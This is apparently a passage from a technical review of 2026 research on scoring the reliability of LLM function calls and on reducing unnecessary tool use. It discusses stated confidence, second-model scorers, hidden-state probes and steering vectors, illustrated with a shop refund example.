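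In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, to state their confidence at every step of research tasks. Confidence at the last step predicted whether the final answer was right with a mean AUROC of 0.85, so stated confidence can rank answers well in larger models. Halfway through, the AUROC was at most 0.60. Agents often switched from one line of search to another (in 87% of runs on one benchmark), so early confidence frequently applied to a path that the agent later abandoned. Li and colleagues compared every confidence score with the final answer, so their study does not show whether step-by-step confidence can identify a faulty call.

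### When repeated calls are identical

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, tested stated confidence and repeated samples on individual function calls, and compared both with scoring by a second model. They studied five models: A1 and A2, two sizes of a widely used closed model; B, a large open model; and C-120b and C-20b, two sizes from another open family. They don't name the models, so readers can't tell whether the results cover the one they use.

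The self-consistency score was the number of calls, out of five sampled per request at a temperature of 0.8, that agreed on the function and arguments. On requests from xLAM, between 94% and 96% of the repeated calls from family A were identical. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, while the best scores from a second model had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77.

Agreement works badly here because it can't separate wrong calls from correct ones when all the samples agree. Suppose that 20 of 100 refund calls are wrong and that the samples disagree on only five requests. Even if all five are errors, the other 15 errors have the same perfect agreement as the 80 correct calls. The AUROC is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63, and it would be lower if some of the five were correct. In the tests, the second model's likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.72 on the requests where all five samples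 agreed. Semantic entropy would have the same problem as agreement, because it also depends on differences between samples.

Family C varied more from sample to sample, and self-consistency reached 0.76 to 0.81 for that family. Neither the best single score from the second model nor a combination of scores was clearly better. Across the five models, self-consistency did worse the more often a model repeated itself. The second model was still cheaper to use, since it processes the call once, whereas self-consistency requires five calls from a more expensive model.

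Near-identical calls are also less common on longer or vaguer tasks. Yagubyan (2026, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*) ran 19 tasks ten times each on six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, at a temperature of 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. For deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as helping to prepare for tomorrow's meetings, argument similarity fell to 0.52.

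That variation did little to predict errors. Agreement on arguments had almost no correlation with success (0.12), since a search phrase or an email can be worded in many acceptable ways. Agreement on tools was more useful: the more consistent half of the model-task combinations succeeded 90% of the time, and the less consistent half 61%. This is a small study of whole tasks, and its grader checked only key arguments, so it could have missed harmful variation in the others. For a shop, the results suggest comparing the functions and amounts in repeated samples and ignoring differences in free text.

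### Four scores from a second model

The second model in *Proxy Confidence* reads the same conversation and function descriptions as the first, together with the call that the first model proposes. It needs no training on the shop's calls, and it doesn't have to write a call of its own. The main scorer is Qwen3-32B, with a 14-billion-parameter version and Gemma 3 27B for comparison. Zhao, Pandey and Misra compute four scores:

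- The likelihood of the argument values is the log-probability that the second model assigns to the values in the finished call. It resembles G-NLL with the sign reversed, but it comes from a different model and leaves out everything except the values.
- The request-adjusted likelihood subtracts the log-probability that the same values would have without the user's request. The paper calls it request-PMI, for pointwise mutual information.
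- For the verdict, the researchers ask the second model whether the call is correct and take the probability of "YES" relative to "YES" and "NO" together.
- Preference among functions tests whether the second model finds the chosen function more likely than the alternatives on the list.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle should get $38, but the shop's model writes `amount=90.00`. Given the whole conversation, the second model assigns 90.00 a probability of 0.45 and 38.00 a probability of 0.40. Scoring by likelihood alone would rank the wrong amount slightly above the right one.

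Now remove the customer's message but keep the order lookup. With no mention of a kettle, refunding the whole order is the obvious guess, so 90.00 gets 0.60 and 38.00 gets 0.20:

| Amount | Probability with the request | Probability without it | Request-adjusted likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.00 (wrong) | 0.45 | 0.60 | ln(0.45 / 0.60) = −0.29 |
| 38.00 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.20 | ln(0.40 / 0.20) = +0.69 |

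The customer's message made $90 less likely and $38 more likely, and the adjusted score reflects this. The score works less well when the correct value has little to do with the message. If the function had a currency argument with US dollars as the default, "USD" might have a probability of 0.95 with or without the message, and would score zero even if it was obviously right.

### How the second model compares with stated confidence

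The table gives AUROCs for model A1's function calls, with Qwen3-32B as the second model. The combined score averages each call's rank on the verdict and its rank on plain likelihood. A dash means the paper reports no value.

| Requests | Verdict | Likelihood | Request-adjusted likelihood | Combined | A1's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn, base | 0.733 | 0.633 | – | 0.720 | 0.703 |
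| BFCL multi-turn, long context | 0.719 | 0.640 | – | 0.700 | 0.682 |
| BFCL V3, short calls | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.700 | 0.636 |
| BFCL Parallel | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| NESTFUL | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| xLAM | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.760 | – | 0.710 |

No score was best in every setting. The verdict was best on the multi-turn conversations, where the label covers a whole turn and there may be many ways to fail. Likelihood was better on NESTFUL, where later calls use the results of earlier ones. The request-adjusted version of likelihood did badly there, perhaps because a value taken from an earlier result depends little on the user's words. When the benchmark withheld the function a request required, preference among functions had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.592 for the verdict and 0.624 for stated confidence. The verdict was close to chance when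 the user had left out a required argument.

The combined score is a reasonable choice for a shop that doesn't know which errors to expect. Across the six kinds of function call where both of its parts were available, it was always within 0.019 of the best score. The verdict alone fell as much as 0.18 behind, and likelihood alone as much as 0.165. But when a default value is likelier than the correct one, the second model's likelihood scores are higher for wrong calls, and the shop needs some labelled calls to find out that it should reverse those scores.

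The verdict's overall advantage over stated confidence is small. Zhao, Pandey and Misra pooled five datasets with 2,439 items and found that the verdict's AUROC was 0.022 higher (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043). The pool includes AppWorld, a coding benchmark on which the verdict did much better than stated confidence, and excludes the missing-argument requests on which the verdict did no better than chance. The advantage on function calls alone could therefore be even smaller.

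On the multi-turn BFCL tasks, stated confidence did as well as the Qwen verdict for the three models outside family A. In six comparisons, the verdict was ahead three times and behind three times, never by more than 0.03. On xLAM, however, stated confidence was near chance for the two C models and 0.65 for B, while request-adjusted likelihood reached 0.72 to 0.79 for the same three models. A model's stated confidence may therefore be less reliable on one kind of request than on another.

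The xLAM results need particular caution because the labels come from matching a reference call, and strict matching rejected many valid xLAM-60K calls in Agarwal and colleagues' tests. A likelihood score may therefore partly predict which wording the reference uses. On xLAM, the second model's verdict performed about as well as stated confidence when that model generated its answer freely, but near chance when the researchers forced "YES" and "NO" and compared the two probabilities.

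Some of the second model's advantage comes from access to probabilities. On five of six datasets, Qwen3-32B's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 lower when it judged the same calls by writing a number from 0 to 100 than when the probability of its verdict was used as the score. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found no such consistent difference in calibration on ordinary benchmarks without tools. Stated confidence was better calibrated on some of the easier tasks, and token probabilities were better calibrated on others. Stated confidence failed worst when the model wrote a high number even though accuracy was low and the token probabilities were spread out.

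A small second model is enough for some of these scores. Reducing the scorer from 32 to 14 billion parameters changed the AUROC of plain likelihood by less than 0.015 in all six comparisons, but the larger model's verdicts were significantly better in six of nine comparisons. On one GPU, the 14B model typically took 123 to 159 milliseconds to score a call.

### What the second model can't see

A second model may reject a correct value because it can't find where the value came from. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scorers that each rate one argument at a time. The paper set each scorer's threshold to accept 80% of correct arguments overall, then compared acceptance rates for values from different sources.

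The scorers judged default values poorly even when the function's description stated them. On single-turn requests with nothing cut from the input, they accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation. Defaults were correct about as often as the visible values (77% and 75% of the time), so a difference in accuracy doesn't justify the gap. The scorer with 27 billion parameters had a gap of 36 points, which suggests that a somewhat larger second model won't eliminate it.

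Ma and colleagues also moved a correct value, along with seven wrong ones, into the result of an earlier call. When the correct value was visible, four scorers had AUROCs between 0.92 and 1.00. When the system's cutoff for long results hid the correct value but left a wrong one visible, the AUROCs fell to between 0.40 and 0.49. The scorers tended to rate the visible wrong value higher than the hidden correct one. In a further test, three of the scorers received the full history, and their AUROCs rose to at least 0.98.

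The refund call would be vulnerable to this. If the shop shortens the conversation before passing it to the second model, the $38 price may be lost while a message in which the customer mentions paying $90 remains. The second model might then approve a $90 refund and block the correct $38 one.

Their remedy is to have another model read the full history without seeing the proposed value and write what the value should be. With this reference in the input, all four scorers reached at least 0.98 on the test with the hidden value. But the scorers also tend to rely on a reference when it is wrong. When the researchers added passages from the history that contained a wrong value, three of the four scorers accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong arguments, while the strongest accepted two. The remedy therefore depends heavily on whether the reference is correct.

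Training a second model specifically to score calls can introduce another bias. *ToolRM* (2025) reports that its trained scorer tended to favour making a call even when no valid call could serve the request. These errors rose from 185 to 210 in its tests.

The method in *Proxy Confidence* fails on τ²-bench mainly because most errors there are missed calls, which leave no call to score. τ²-bench also has no labels for whether each call was correct, so Zhao, Pandey and Misra withdrew an earlier result on the benchmark and make no claim about its individual calls.

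### Code is a different case

For A1, the second model's largest lead over stated confidence was on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where its verdict had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for A1's own confidence. That test covered 139 solutions and used a large open model as the scorer instead of Qwen3-32B. On AppWorld, where an agent writes Python to operate simulated apps, the figures were 0.894 and 0.788. On database queries they were 0.733 and 0.715, a difference that was not statistically significant. Checking a program may be easier than writing one, and a program gives the second model a whole solution to check, whereas a refund call contains only two values.

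### Reviewing calls and returning the score to the model

A shop could use the score to send doubtful calls to an employee. Zhao, Pandey and Misra simulated this by accepting the highest-scoring half of the calls and measuring their accuracy. No human reviewers took part, so the test doesn't show how many of the other calls a person would have corrected.

On 2,388 BFCL items, accuracy rose from 69.2% for all calls to 74.3% for the accepted half. On xLAM, it rose from 36.7% to 52.4%. If a correct BFCL call gains one point, a wrong one loses nine, and a withheld one gains nothing, accepting half reduces the average loss per request from about 2.1 points to 0.8, which is still worse than executing nothing. If a wrong call loses only one point, accepting half gains an average of 0.24 points per request, while accepting everything gains 0.38. The score can therefore limit serious mistakes, but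 on these requests it is too weak to make the accepted calls safe.

The method performed much better when the researchers inserted the errors themselves. With one corrupted call in each run, accuracy in the accepted half rose from 54% to 84% on xLAM, and from 61% to 83% on NESTFUL. Inserted errors are probably easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes, so we can infer little from these results about how many wrong refunds an employee would catch.

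In another test, A1 and A2 saw the scores for their own calls and were asked to correct any mistakes. In a control condition, the same scores were attached to different calls. On xLAM, A1's success rate after review was 14.8% with the correct scores and 6.6% with no scores, and both models did better with the correct scores than with the mismatched ones. On NESTFUL and BFCL V4, the scores made no significant difference. There the models could recompute a value or reread the real result of a call, and reviewing without scores was enough.

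A live version of the test returned the score together with each tool result, so that A2 could change its next step. The tasks involved shell commands and Python, and the outcome was success on the whole task:

| Information returned with each result | Shell tasks completed | AppWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| Random number from 0 to 1 | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| Combined score from the second model | 51.8% | 73.1% |

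The real score helped significantly more than a random number only on the shell tasks. On AppWorld, a random number helped just as much, so the model may simply have taken more care. Without the random numbers, both benchmarks would have seemed to support the method. In the shell benchmark's published example runs, about half of the wrong steps produced normal-looking output with no error message, while faulty Python in AppWorld usually raised an error that the model could read. A $90 refund would also go through without an error, so a real score might help there, but the live test included no such function calls.

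### Good ranking still leaves calibration to be tested

*Proxy Confidence* evaluates its scores by AUROC and reports no calibration error. Two of its four scores are sums or differences of log-probabilities, which are not estimates of how often a call is correct. The verdict is between 0 and 1 but is not necessarily a calibrated probability. In Ma and colleagues' tests on one benchmark, Qwen3-8B needed a threshold as low as 0.002 on its "Yes" probability to accept 80% of correct arguments, while another scorer needed 0.631. Setting both thresholds at 0.9 would block a large share of correct calls.

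Low calibration error would not be enough either. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration error and AUROC for whole tasks. Its score was the average probability a second model assigned to the tokens of an agent's final action. On a set of software repairs, the score had a calibration error of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.47. It looked accurate because its mean was 0.69 and the agents succeeded 73% of the time, but it did not help tell successes from failures, much like the constant score of 0.70 for the ten refund calls.

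Asking a strong second model to state its confidence gave worse results. GPT-5.6 Sol read complete records of office tasks that agents finished correctly 39% of the time, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.58 and an AUROC of 0.50. With that success rate, the calibration error implies an average confidence of about 97%. King and colleagues reduced the error to 0.13 with a smaller model, Qwen-3.8 27B, by splitting each task into claims, asking the model for its confidence in each one, and multiplying the answers. The AUROC rose only to 0.62.

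For single calls, the second model's scores need to be corrected using labelled calls, like any other score. The shop should repeat the correction after changing either model or how much of the conversation the second model reads.

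## Whether models know when no tool is needed

The confidence scores covered so far apply to a call that a model has already written. But an unnecessary call, such as a help-page search for the meaning of "refurbished", can have the right function and arguments, so checking its contents won't show that it was unnecessary.

Models make many unnecessary tool calls. On one benchmark, a simple classifier predicts from a model's hidden states whether the model needs a tool, with an AUROC of about 0.9. This accuracy makes the classifier useful for reducing unnecessary calls, but it is weaker evidence that the model knows its own limits, because the classifier may be detecting how hard a question looks.

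### Need, benefit and cost

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, run each request three times: without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to choose. Let s₀ be the score of the answer without the tool and s₁ the score with it, both between 0 and 1. They define the model as needing the tool if s₀ is below an acceptable level, and call the tool's benefit, s₁ − s₀, its utility.

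No score can exceed 1, so the benefit is at most 1 − s₀, and a tool can't improve the score of a model that already answers perfectly. A model may also need help that the tool can't give. If the help pages never define "refurbished", searching them won't help a model that can't define the word itself.

A tool call is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to the shop and a search raises the chance of one from 90% to 94%. The search is then worth making only if its price, plus the dollar value of the customer's wait, is less than 4 cents. If the shop can run only K searches, it should use them on the K requests with the largest positive benefits.

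The need for a tool depends only on the model and the request. The benefit of calling it also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses the result, so the benefit should be harder to predict.

These definitions suit tools that help a model answer a question. They matter less for `issue_refund`, because a model can't send money without calling a tool. In the shop, most of the avoidable calls would be searches.

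### When a tool makes the answer worse

Wu, Lee and colleagues tested seven models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.5, with a web search and a calculator. For search, the models had to describe 500 names taken from ChatGPT conversations and answer 500 real user queries and 314 short factual questions from BFCL. For the calculator, they were given 1,319 word problems with large numbers and two sets of 1,000 multiplications. The score for open-ended answers is the share of factual claims that GPT-4o judged correct after searching the web.

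GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the 500 names. Searching moved 154 of those answers into a higher band of accuracy, left 188 in the same band and moved eight into a lower one. On the other 150 names, where the model already did well, searching moved 48 answers into a lower band. For example, the model scored 1.0 on "Sky Blue" when it described the colour without searching, but 0.58 when a search returned pages about Coventry City, a football club with that nickname, and it wrote about the club instead.

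A calculator never returns an irrelevant page, but requiring models to use one on the word problems still lowered accuracy for six of the seven, because they also had to work out what to calculate and then use the result properly. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 18% to 2%. When asked to square 1,000 numbers of up to 40 digits, the same model got every answer wrong, with or without the calculator.

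### How well models choose for themselves

Given a free choice, models often called the calculator when they didn't need it. GPT-5.5 multiplied short lists of numbers with 99% accuracy unaided, yet used the calculator on 66% of them. GPT-OSS-120B was 90% accurate and used it on 61%. Mistral Small 3.1, by contrast, never searched on the names, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

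The researchers also asked each model whether it needed help, without mentioning a tool. The answers changed with the wording of the question, and for some models they had little connection with what the model then did. GPT-5.5 sometimes called a tool after answering that it needed no help.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the names without search and 0.86 with search every time. Taking the better of the two answers for each name gives 0.94, which Wu, Lee and colleagues treat as the optimum for choosing when to search. They acknowledge that no real system could see both results before choosing. Taking the better of two noisy scores also raises the average even if the tool does nothing. For example, if every answer scored 0.8 or 1.0 with equal probability, both policies would average 0.90, but the better of the two answers would average 0.95. GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1, and the judge's verdicts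 add more noise, so better choices about when to search probably couldn't close the whole gap between 0.86 and 0.94.

### Spending a limited number of searches

The same experiments tested whether models can keep their calls within a budget. The prompt stated a price per call and a total budget of $10,000 for 500 questions. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. When the prompt left out the number of calls remaining and models had to work it out, none kept to the budget.

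As an alternative, Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a small neural network for each open model to predict need from the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The networks' AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 on the names and from 0.50 to 0.88 on the BFCL questions. They then assigned searches to the names with the highest predicted need.

The table gives the results on the names when search was allowed for at most 40% of them. The random-choice column is calculated as the point 40% of the way from the score without search to the score with search every time.

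| Model | No search | Always search | Random 40% | Model's own choices | Need estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

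GPT-OSS-120B chose well, matching the estimator while using only 30% of its possible searches, compared with the estimator's 40%. Qwen3-30B-A3B also did clearly better than chance. Qwen3-30B Instruct, Llama and Gemma did no better, or barely better, than random choice because they tried to search for nearly every name and only their first 200 searches counted.

The estimator beat random choice for every model except Mistral, for which its AUROC was only 0.55. The comparison somewhat favors the estimator because it ranked all 500 names in advance, while the models handled them one at a time. A deployed system can't rank future questions in advance, so it would have to use a threshold instead.

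High need did not always mean that a call would help. On the word problems, letting the need estimator decide when to call the calculator cut Mistral's accuracy from 51% to 43%, because the tool usually made this model worse. The researchers also trained estimators of a call's benefit, but these brought smaller and less consistent gains. Adding a description of the tool to the input didn't reliably help either.

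### A benchmark with needed and unneeded calls

In most function-calling benchmarks every task requires a tool, so they can't measure overuse. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool in which some tasks need one and others don't. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and kind of task, and it covers three reasons for needing help:

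- Calculation: the model knows the operation, but the numbers may be too large. An easy task is 20 + 20, and a hard one multiplies numbers in the billions.
- Knowledge: the model may not have the fact. An easy task asks for the capital of France, and a hard one asks about an invented organization that exists only in the benchmark's documents.
- Execution: the model knows the rules but may lose track of the steps. An easy task asks what `print(2+3)` outputs, and a hard one requires tracing a program through 20 or more rounds of a loop.

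Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. In 15 environments, each task needs at most one lookup or calculation. In the other three environments, each task needs three in sequence. There are 1,080 training tasks and 2,700 test tasks. Without tools, the six models Sun and colleagues tested solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

With tools available and no special instructions, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, about two per task, although it could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks without tools. Qwen3 1.7B made 864 calls on the same tasks, but it is a poor example of overuse because it could solve only 37% of them without tools and therefore needed many of those calls.

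### Telling the model to call less

Sun and colleagues tried to reduce unnecessary calls by telling the models in the prompt that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. In the 15 simpler environments, this reduced calls by an average of 0.46 per task but lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, or about 18 points for each call avoided. If a right answer is worth $1, the instruction is worthwhile only when a call costs more than about 18 cents.

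They conclude that prompts reduce calls indiscriminately, because each call saved lowered scores by 31.5 points on hard tasks and 11.3 on easy ones. But a larger drop is expected on hard tasks, where more of the calls are needed. The prompt also cut more calls on easy tasks (0.55 per task) than on hard ones (0.35), so the reduction was partly selective.

The effect behind this average also differed sharply between models. The instruction lowered accuracy by 16 to 19 points for each of the three smaller Qwen models. For Qwen3 32B, it cut calls by 20% and lowered accuracy by less than one point, and for the two Llama models, it cut calls by more than 20% while accuracy rose slightly. On the chained tasks, the instruction cut Qwen3 4B's calls from 1,719 to 83, and its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.6%. It therefore makes sense for a developer to try this simple remedy first and measure the effect.

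Sun and colleagues also had the models reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. For Qwen3 14B, this cut tool calls by 28% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy fell much further for the Llama models, from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8B model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70B model. These models wrote that they were going to call a tool but never produced a valid call, and the 70B model made no calls at all in 2,250 tasks. The Llama models failed to produce the right format after reasoning, so these results are weak evidence about whether they can judge when they need a tool.

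### A probe that chooses the first sentence

Unlike the classifiers for wrong calls, the When2Tool probe works before the model writes anything. Sun and colleagues build and use it as follows:

1. Make the model answer each of 900 training tasks without tools. A wrong answer gets the label "tool needed" and a right answer gets "not needed".
2. Run the prompt through the model once and record the hidden state at the last token, in every layer.
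3. Train a logistic regression to predict the label from these numbers.
4. For a new task, compare the probe's output with a threshold. If the output is lower, start the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, start it with "I need to use a tool for this question."
5. Let the model continue from that sentence.

On 2,250 test tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models, and it was still above 0.81 with only 90 training tasks. The probe adds less than a millisecond because the model has to process the prompt anyway. However, the model can ignore the sentence and do the opposite.

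The next table compares three policies on those tasks, with accuracy first and the total number of calls second. The threshold for the probe is 0.5. (The number of calls for Qwen3 1.7B under the prompt is an estimate from the published average.)

| Model | No special instruction | Told to use tools sparingly | Probe chooses first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 88.2%, 2,709 | 70.2%, about 1,600 | 88.3%, 2,128 |
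| Qwen3 4B | 89.2%, 2,118 | 70.7%, 484 | 88.5%, 1,309 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.7%, 2,211 | 77.3%, 1,020 | 92.4%, 1,227 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.1%, 2,404 | 93.3%, 1,912 | 90.1%, 1,155 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5%, 3,708 | 81.4%, 2,868 | 69.7%, 2,381 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1%, 4,377 | 84.2%, 3,431 | 88.3%, 2,871 |

On average, the probe cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. Each saved call lowered the chance of a right answer by 3.6 points, so if a right answer is worth $1, the method is worth using when a call costs at least about 4 cents. The prompt lost far more accuracy per saved call on average.

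Llama 3.1 8B lost almost ten points of accuracy with the probe and did better with the plain instruction. Llama 3.3 70B gained five points, but little of that gain came from the probe. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 starts the model's response with "I can solve this directly" much more often, yet its calls only fell from 2,976 to 2,804 and its accuracy hardly changed. Sun and colleagues say the model largely ignored the sentence's meaning. Starting its response with either sentence seems to have been enough to change its behaviour. The case for the probe therefore rests on the Qwen models, which on average made 39% fewer calls and lost 1.5 points of accuracy.

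A developer can adjust the threshold to balance accuracy against the number of calls. At a threshold of 0.3, Qwen3 32B was 93.2% accurate, matching its accuracy under the "sparingly" prompt while making about 400 fewer calls (1,493). But the published results don't show that a probe output of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% chance of needing a tool. The researchers report AUROC and accuracy, not calibration error. They also halve the probe's raw score before converting it to a probability, which changes the values but not the ranking. A developer who wants to set the threshold from the price of a call would first have to check the probabilities against labelled tasks.

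### Fewer searches for other reasons

Sun and colleagues also tried the method with Qwen3 4B on six sets of open questions that the model answers with the help of a search engine. They trained a new probe on half of each set and report up to 56% fewer searches without a loss of accuracy. Their full results include a telling comparison. One of the prompts they tested says that using the tool is mandatory:

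| Questions | No special instruction | Told that searching is mandatory | Probe, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 26.0%, 802 | 26.0%, 367 | 28.8%, 404 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4%, 670 | 36.0%, 312 | 39.2%, 297 |
| Bamboogle | 25.4%, 188 | 30.2%, 78 | 34.9%, 87 |
| MuSiQue | 19.6%, 829 | 20.4%, 362 | 20.4%, 431 |

Ordering the model to search cut its searches by more than half, probably because it stopped repeating searches on the same question. The order can't have worked by helping the model identify questions it could already answer. Much of the probe's reduction in searches on these four sets may also come from fewer repeated searches.

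The probe was more accurate than the mandatory prompt on three of the four sets, but the differences are small. The 2.8-point difference on HotpotQA is seven questions out of 250, and the researchers picked the best of five thresholds after seeing the test results. On Natural Questions, the probe saved only 6% of searches and lost 2.8 points of accuracy.

### Does the probe detect self-knowledge?

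The paper's title claims that models "already know" when to call tools. A classifier trained on 900 labelled examples can predict a model's failures from its hidden states. But those states also contain a great deal of information about the question, and they differ between hard and easy questions, so the classifier may be detecting difficulty rather than any knowledge the model has of when it needs a tool. Even someone who had never used the model could guess that it will add 20 + 20 correctly and fail on a sum with twelve-digit numbers.

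Qwen3 14B failed without tools on about 22% of the benchmark's easy tasks, 42% of the medium ones and 85% of the hard ones. The difficulty level alone would predict these failures with an AUROC of about 0.78. The probe reached 0.96 overall and between 0.83 and 0.96 within individual levels, so it captures considerably more than the difficulty level.

The extra information could still be the type of task. The easy tasks include both naming the capital of France and giving the MD5 hash of a common word, a 32-character code that few models will have memorized. Telling hashes from capitals would improve the ranking within the easy level, even if the score didn't reflect what this particular model can do. Sun and colleagues don't report a comparison with a score based only on past averages, which here would be each environment's failure rate at each level. The classifiers for wrong calls lack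 the same kind of check.

They do report three tests that bear on the question. In one, they trained a second probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones, with no information about which tasks the model had solved. On Qwen3 4B, the original probe reached 88.5% accuracy with 0.58 calls per task, while the difficulty probe reached 85.5% with 0.64, so labels based on the model's own failures help. But the difficulty probe had a third less training data, none of it from medium-difficulty tasks, and the researchers say the result does not rule out surface cues.

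In another test, they trained the probe on three of the five simpler environments in each category and tested it on all five. The results closely followed those of the full probe. This is a weak test of transfer, because three-fifths of the test tasks came from environments used in training, and the two new environments belonged to the same category.

The strongest transfer result comes from the six sets of open questions, where the When2Tool probe for Qwen3 4B predicted whether a tool was needed with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.80, without retraining. That is well below its 0.95 on When2Tool, but probes trained on the new questions reached only 0.64 to 0.84. The probe therefore detects something that is not specific to the benchmark's environments. This could be the model's uncertainty about a fact, or something visible in the text, such as a rare name or a question with several parts.

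Wu, Lee and colleagues also trained T5-large, an older and much smaller language model, to predict from the text alone which names needed a search. Its choices gave GPT-OSS-120B a score of 0.71 with 348 searches, no better than picking 348 names at random. The estimator that used hidden states scored 0.76 or 0.78 (the paper gives both figures) with a similar number of searches. This favors the hidden states, but T5-large was trained on only 400 names in each round and may contain little information about them. A large, current model given the same text would be a stronger baseline.

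A more direct test, which neither paper includes, is whether a probe built on one model's hidden states predicts that model's failures better than a second model's. If it did, particularly on questions that only one of the two models can answer, that would be good evidence of self-knowledge. If it predicted both models' failures equally well, it would be measuring how hard the questions are.

The claim that models know when no tool is needed but fail to act on it also depends on how the model is asked. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability of "No" in place of the probe's output. At about 0.76 calls per task, this gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe. A simple question therefore recovers much of the information, and the hidden states add a few points. Asking is useful for teams that use closed models because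 it needs no access to hidden states, though this version does need token probabilities.

### A direction that starts and stops calls

Even if a model's hidden states contain information about whether a tool is needed, the model may not use it when deciding whether to call one. To find out what controls the decision, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the effect. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* with seven open models, mainly Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B starts every tool call with a special marker, so its first token shows whether it has decided to make one.

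Researchers wrote 500 pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. The model calls the tool when the verb is "write" and answers in prose when it is "discuss". For 300 of the pairs, they took the difference between the two requests' hidden states in layer 24 at the last token of the prompt, then averaged these differences into one vector. In the other 200 pairs, adding this vector to the "discuss" requests made the model start a call every time, and subtracting it from the "write" requests stopped every call.

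The vector also worked outside coding. After the researchers adjusted its length, it started and stopped calls for web searches, database queries and emails. They also applied the original vector to customer-service conversations from τ²-bench with thousands of tokens of history. Subtracting it stopped 37% of the calls, and adding it started a call on 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in prose. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of the decisions. The effect varied by model, and on Granite 3.3 8B it was much weaker outside the coding requests.

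This is causal evidence about when models call tools, but not about whether they need them, because the pairs vary what the user wants and not what the model can do. "Refund my kettle" requires `issue_refund`, and "explain how refunds work" doesn't, however well the model knows the shop's policy. Gong and colleagues name one group of internal features "non-necessity", but they based the name on the texts that activate those features most. They did not measure whether the model could have completed the requests without a tool, or check whether the calls that the vector stopped were the unnecessary ones. They also state that they don't assess whether calls are correct.

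Their results do suggest that the tool-calling prompt itself is one cause of overuse. This prompt contains a role description, a list of functions, and a template for formatting calls. With all three, neutrally worded coding requests led to a call with an average probability of 0.85. With only the template, the probability was close to 1 even for requests to discuss the code. Without the template, it was close to zero, which is less surprising because the model had no instructions for writing a call. Words like "discuss" seem to prevent calls by suppressing a tendency that the prompt has already created. Setting just five of the suppressing features to zero made the model call a function on 25.5% of the "discuss" requests.

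If calling is the default and the request has to suppress it, a model could have good information about its own ability and still make needless calls, as Sun and colleagues propose. To test this, researchers could keep the wording the same, vary whether the model can answer unaided, and measure how far the hidden state moves along the calling vector. A small movement would mean the model has the information but hardly uses it. Neither study rules out the simpler explanation that this information is not knowledge of the model's own ability.

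### Training models to call less

One could also train the model itself. An early example is SMART, which Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues presented in 2025 as a "self-aware agent for tool overuse mitigation". Wu, Lee and colleagues list it among methods that fine-tune a model's signals of uncertainty, but neither they nor Sun and colleagues tested it.

Another method from 2025, by Xu and colleagues, trains a model to call a tool only when its confidence is low. According to Sun and colleagues, the method cut calls by about half on arithmetic and factual questions. But the tools in that study always returned the correct answer, so no call could do harm the way the search for "Sky Blue" did.

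Sun and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning, using the same 900 tasks as for the probe. Each training example was the model's own direct answer if it had solved the task unaided, or a full run with the tool if it had failed. Accuracy rose by two to three points for all three models. Tool calls fell by 18% for Qwen3 1.7B but rose slightly for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

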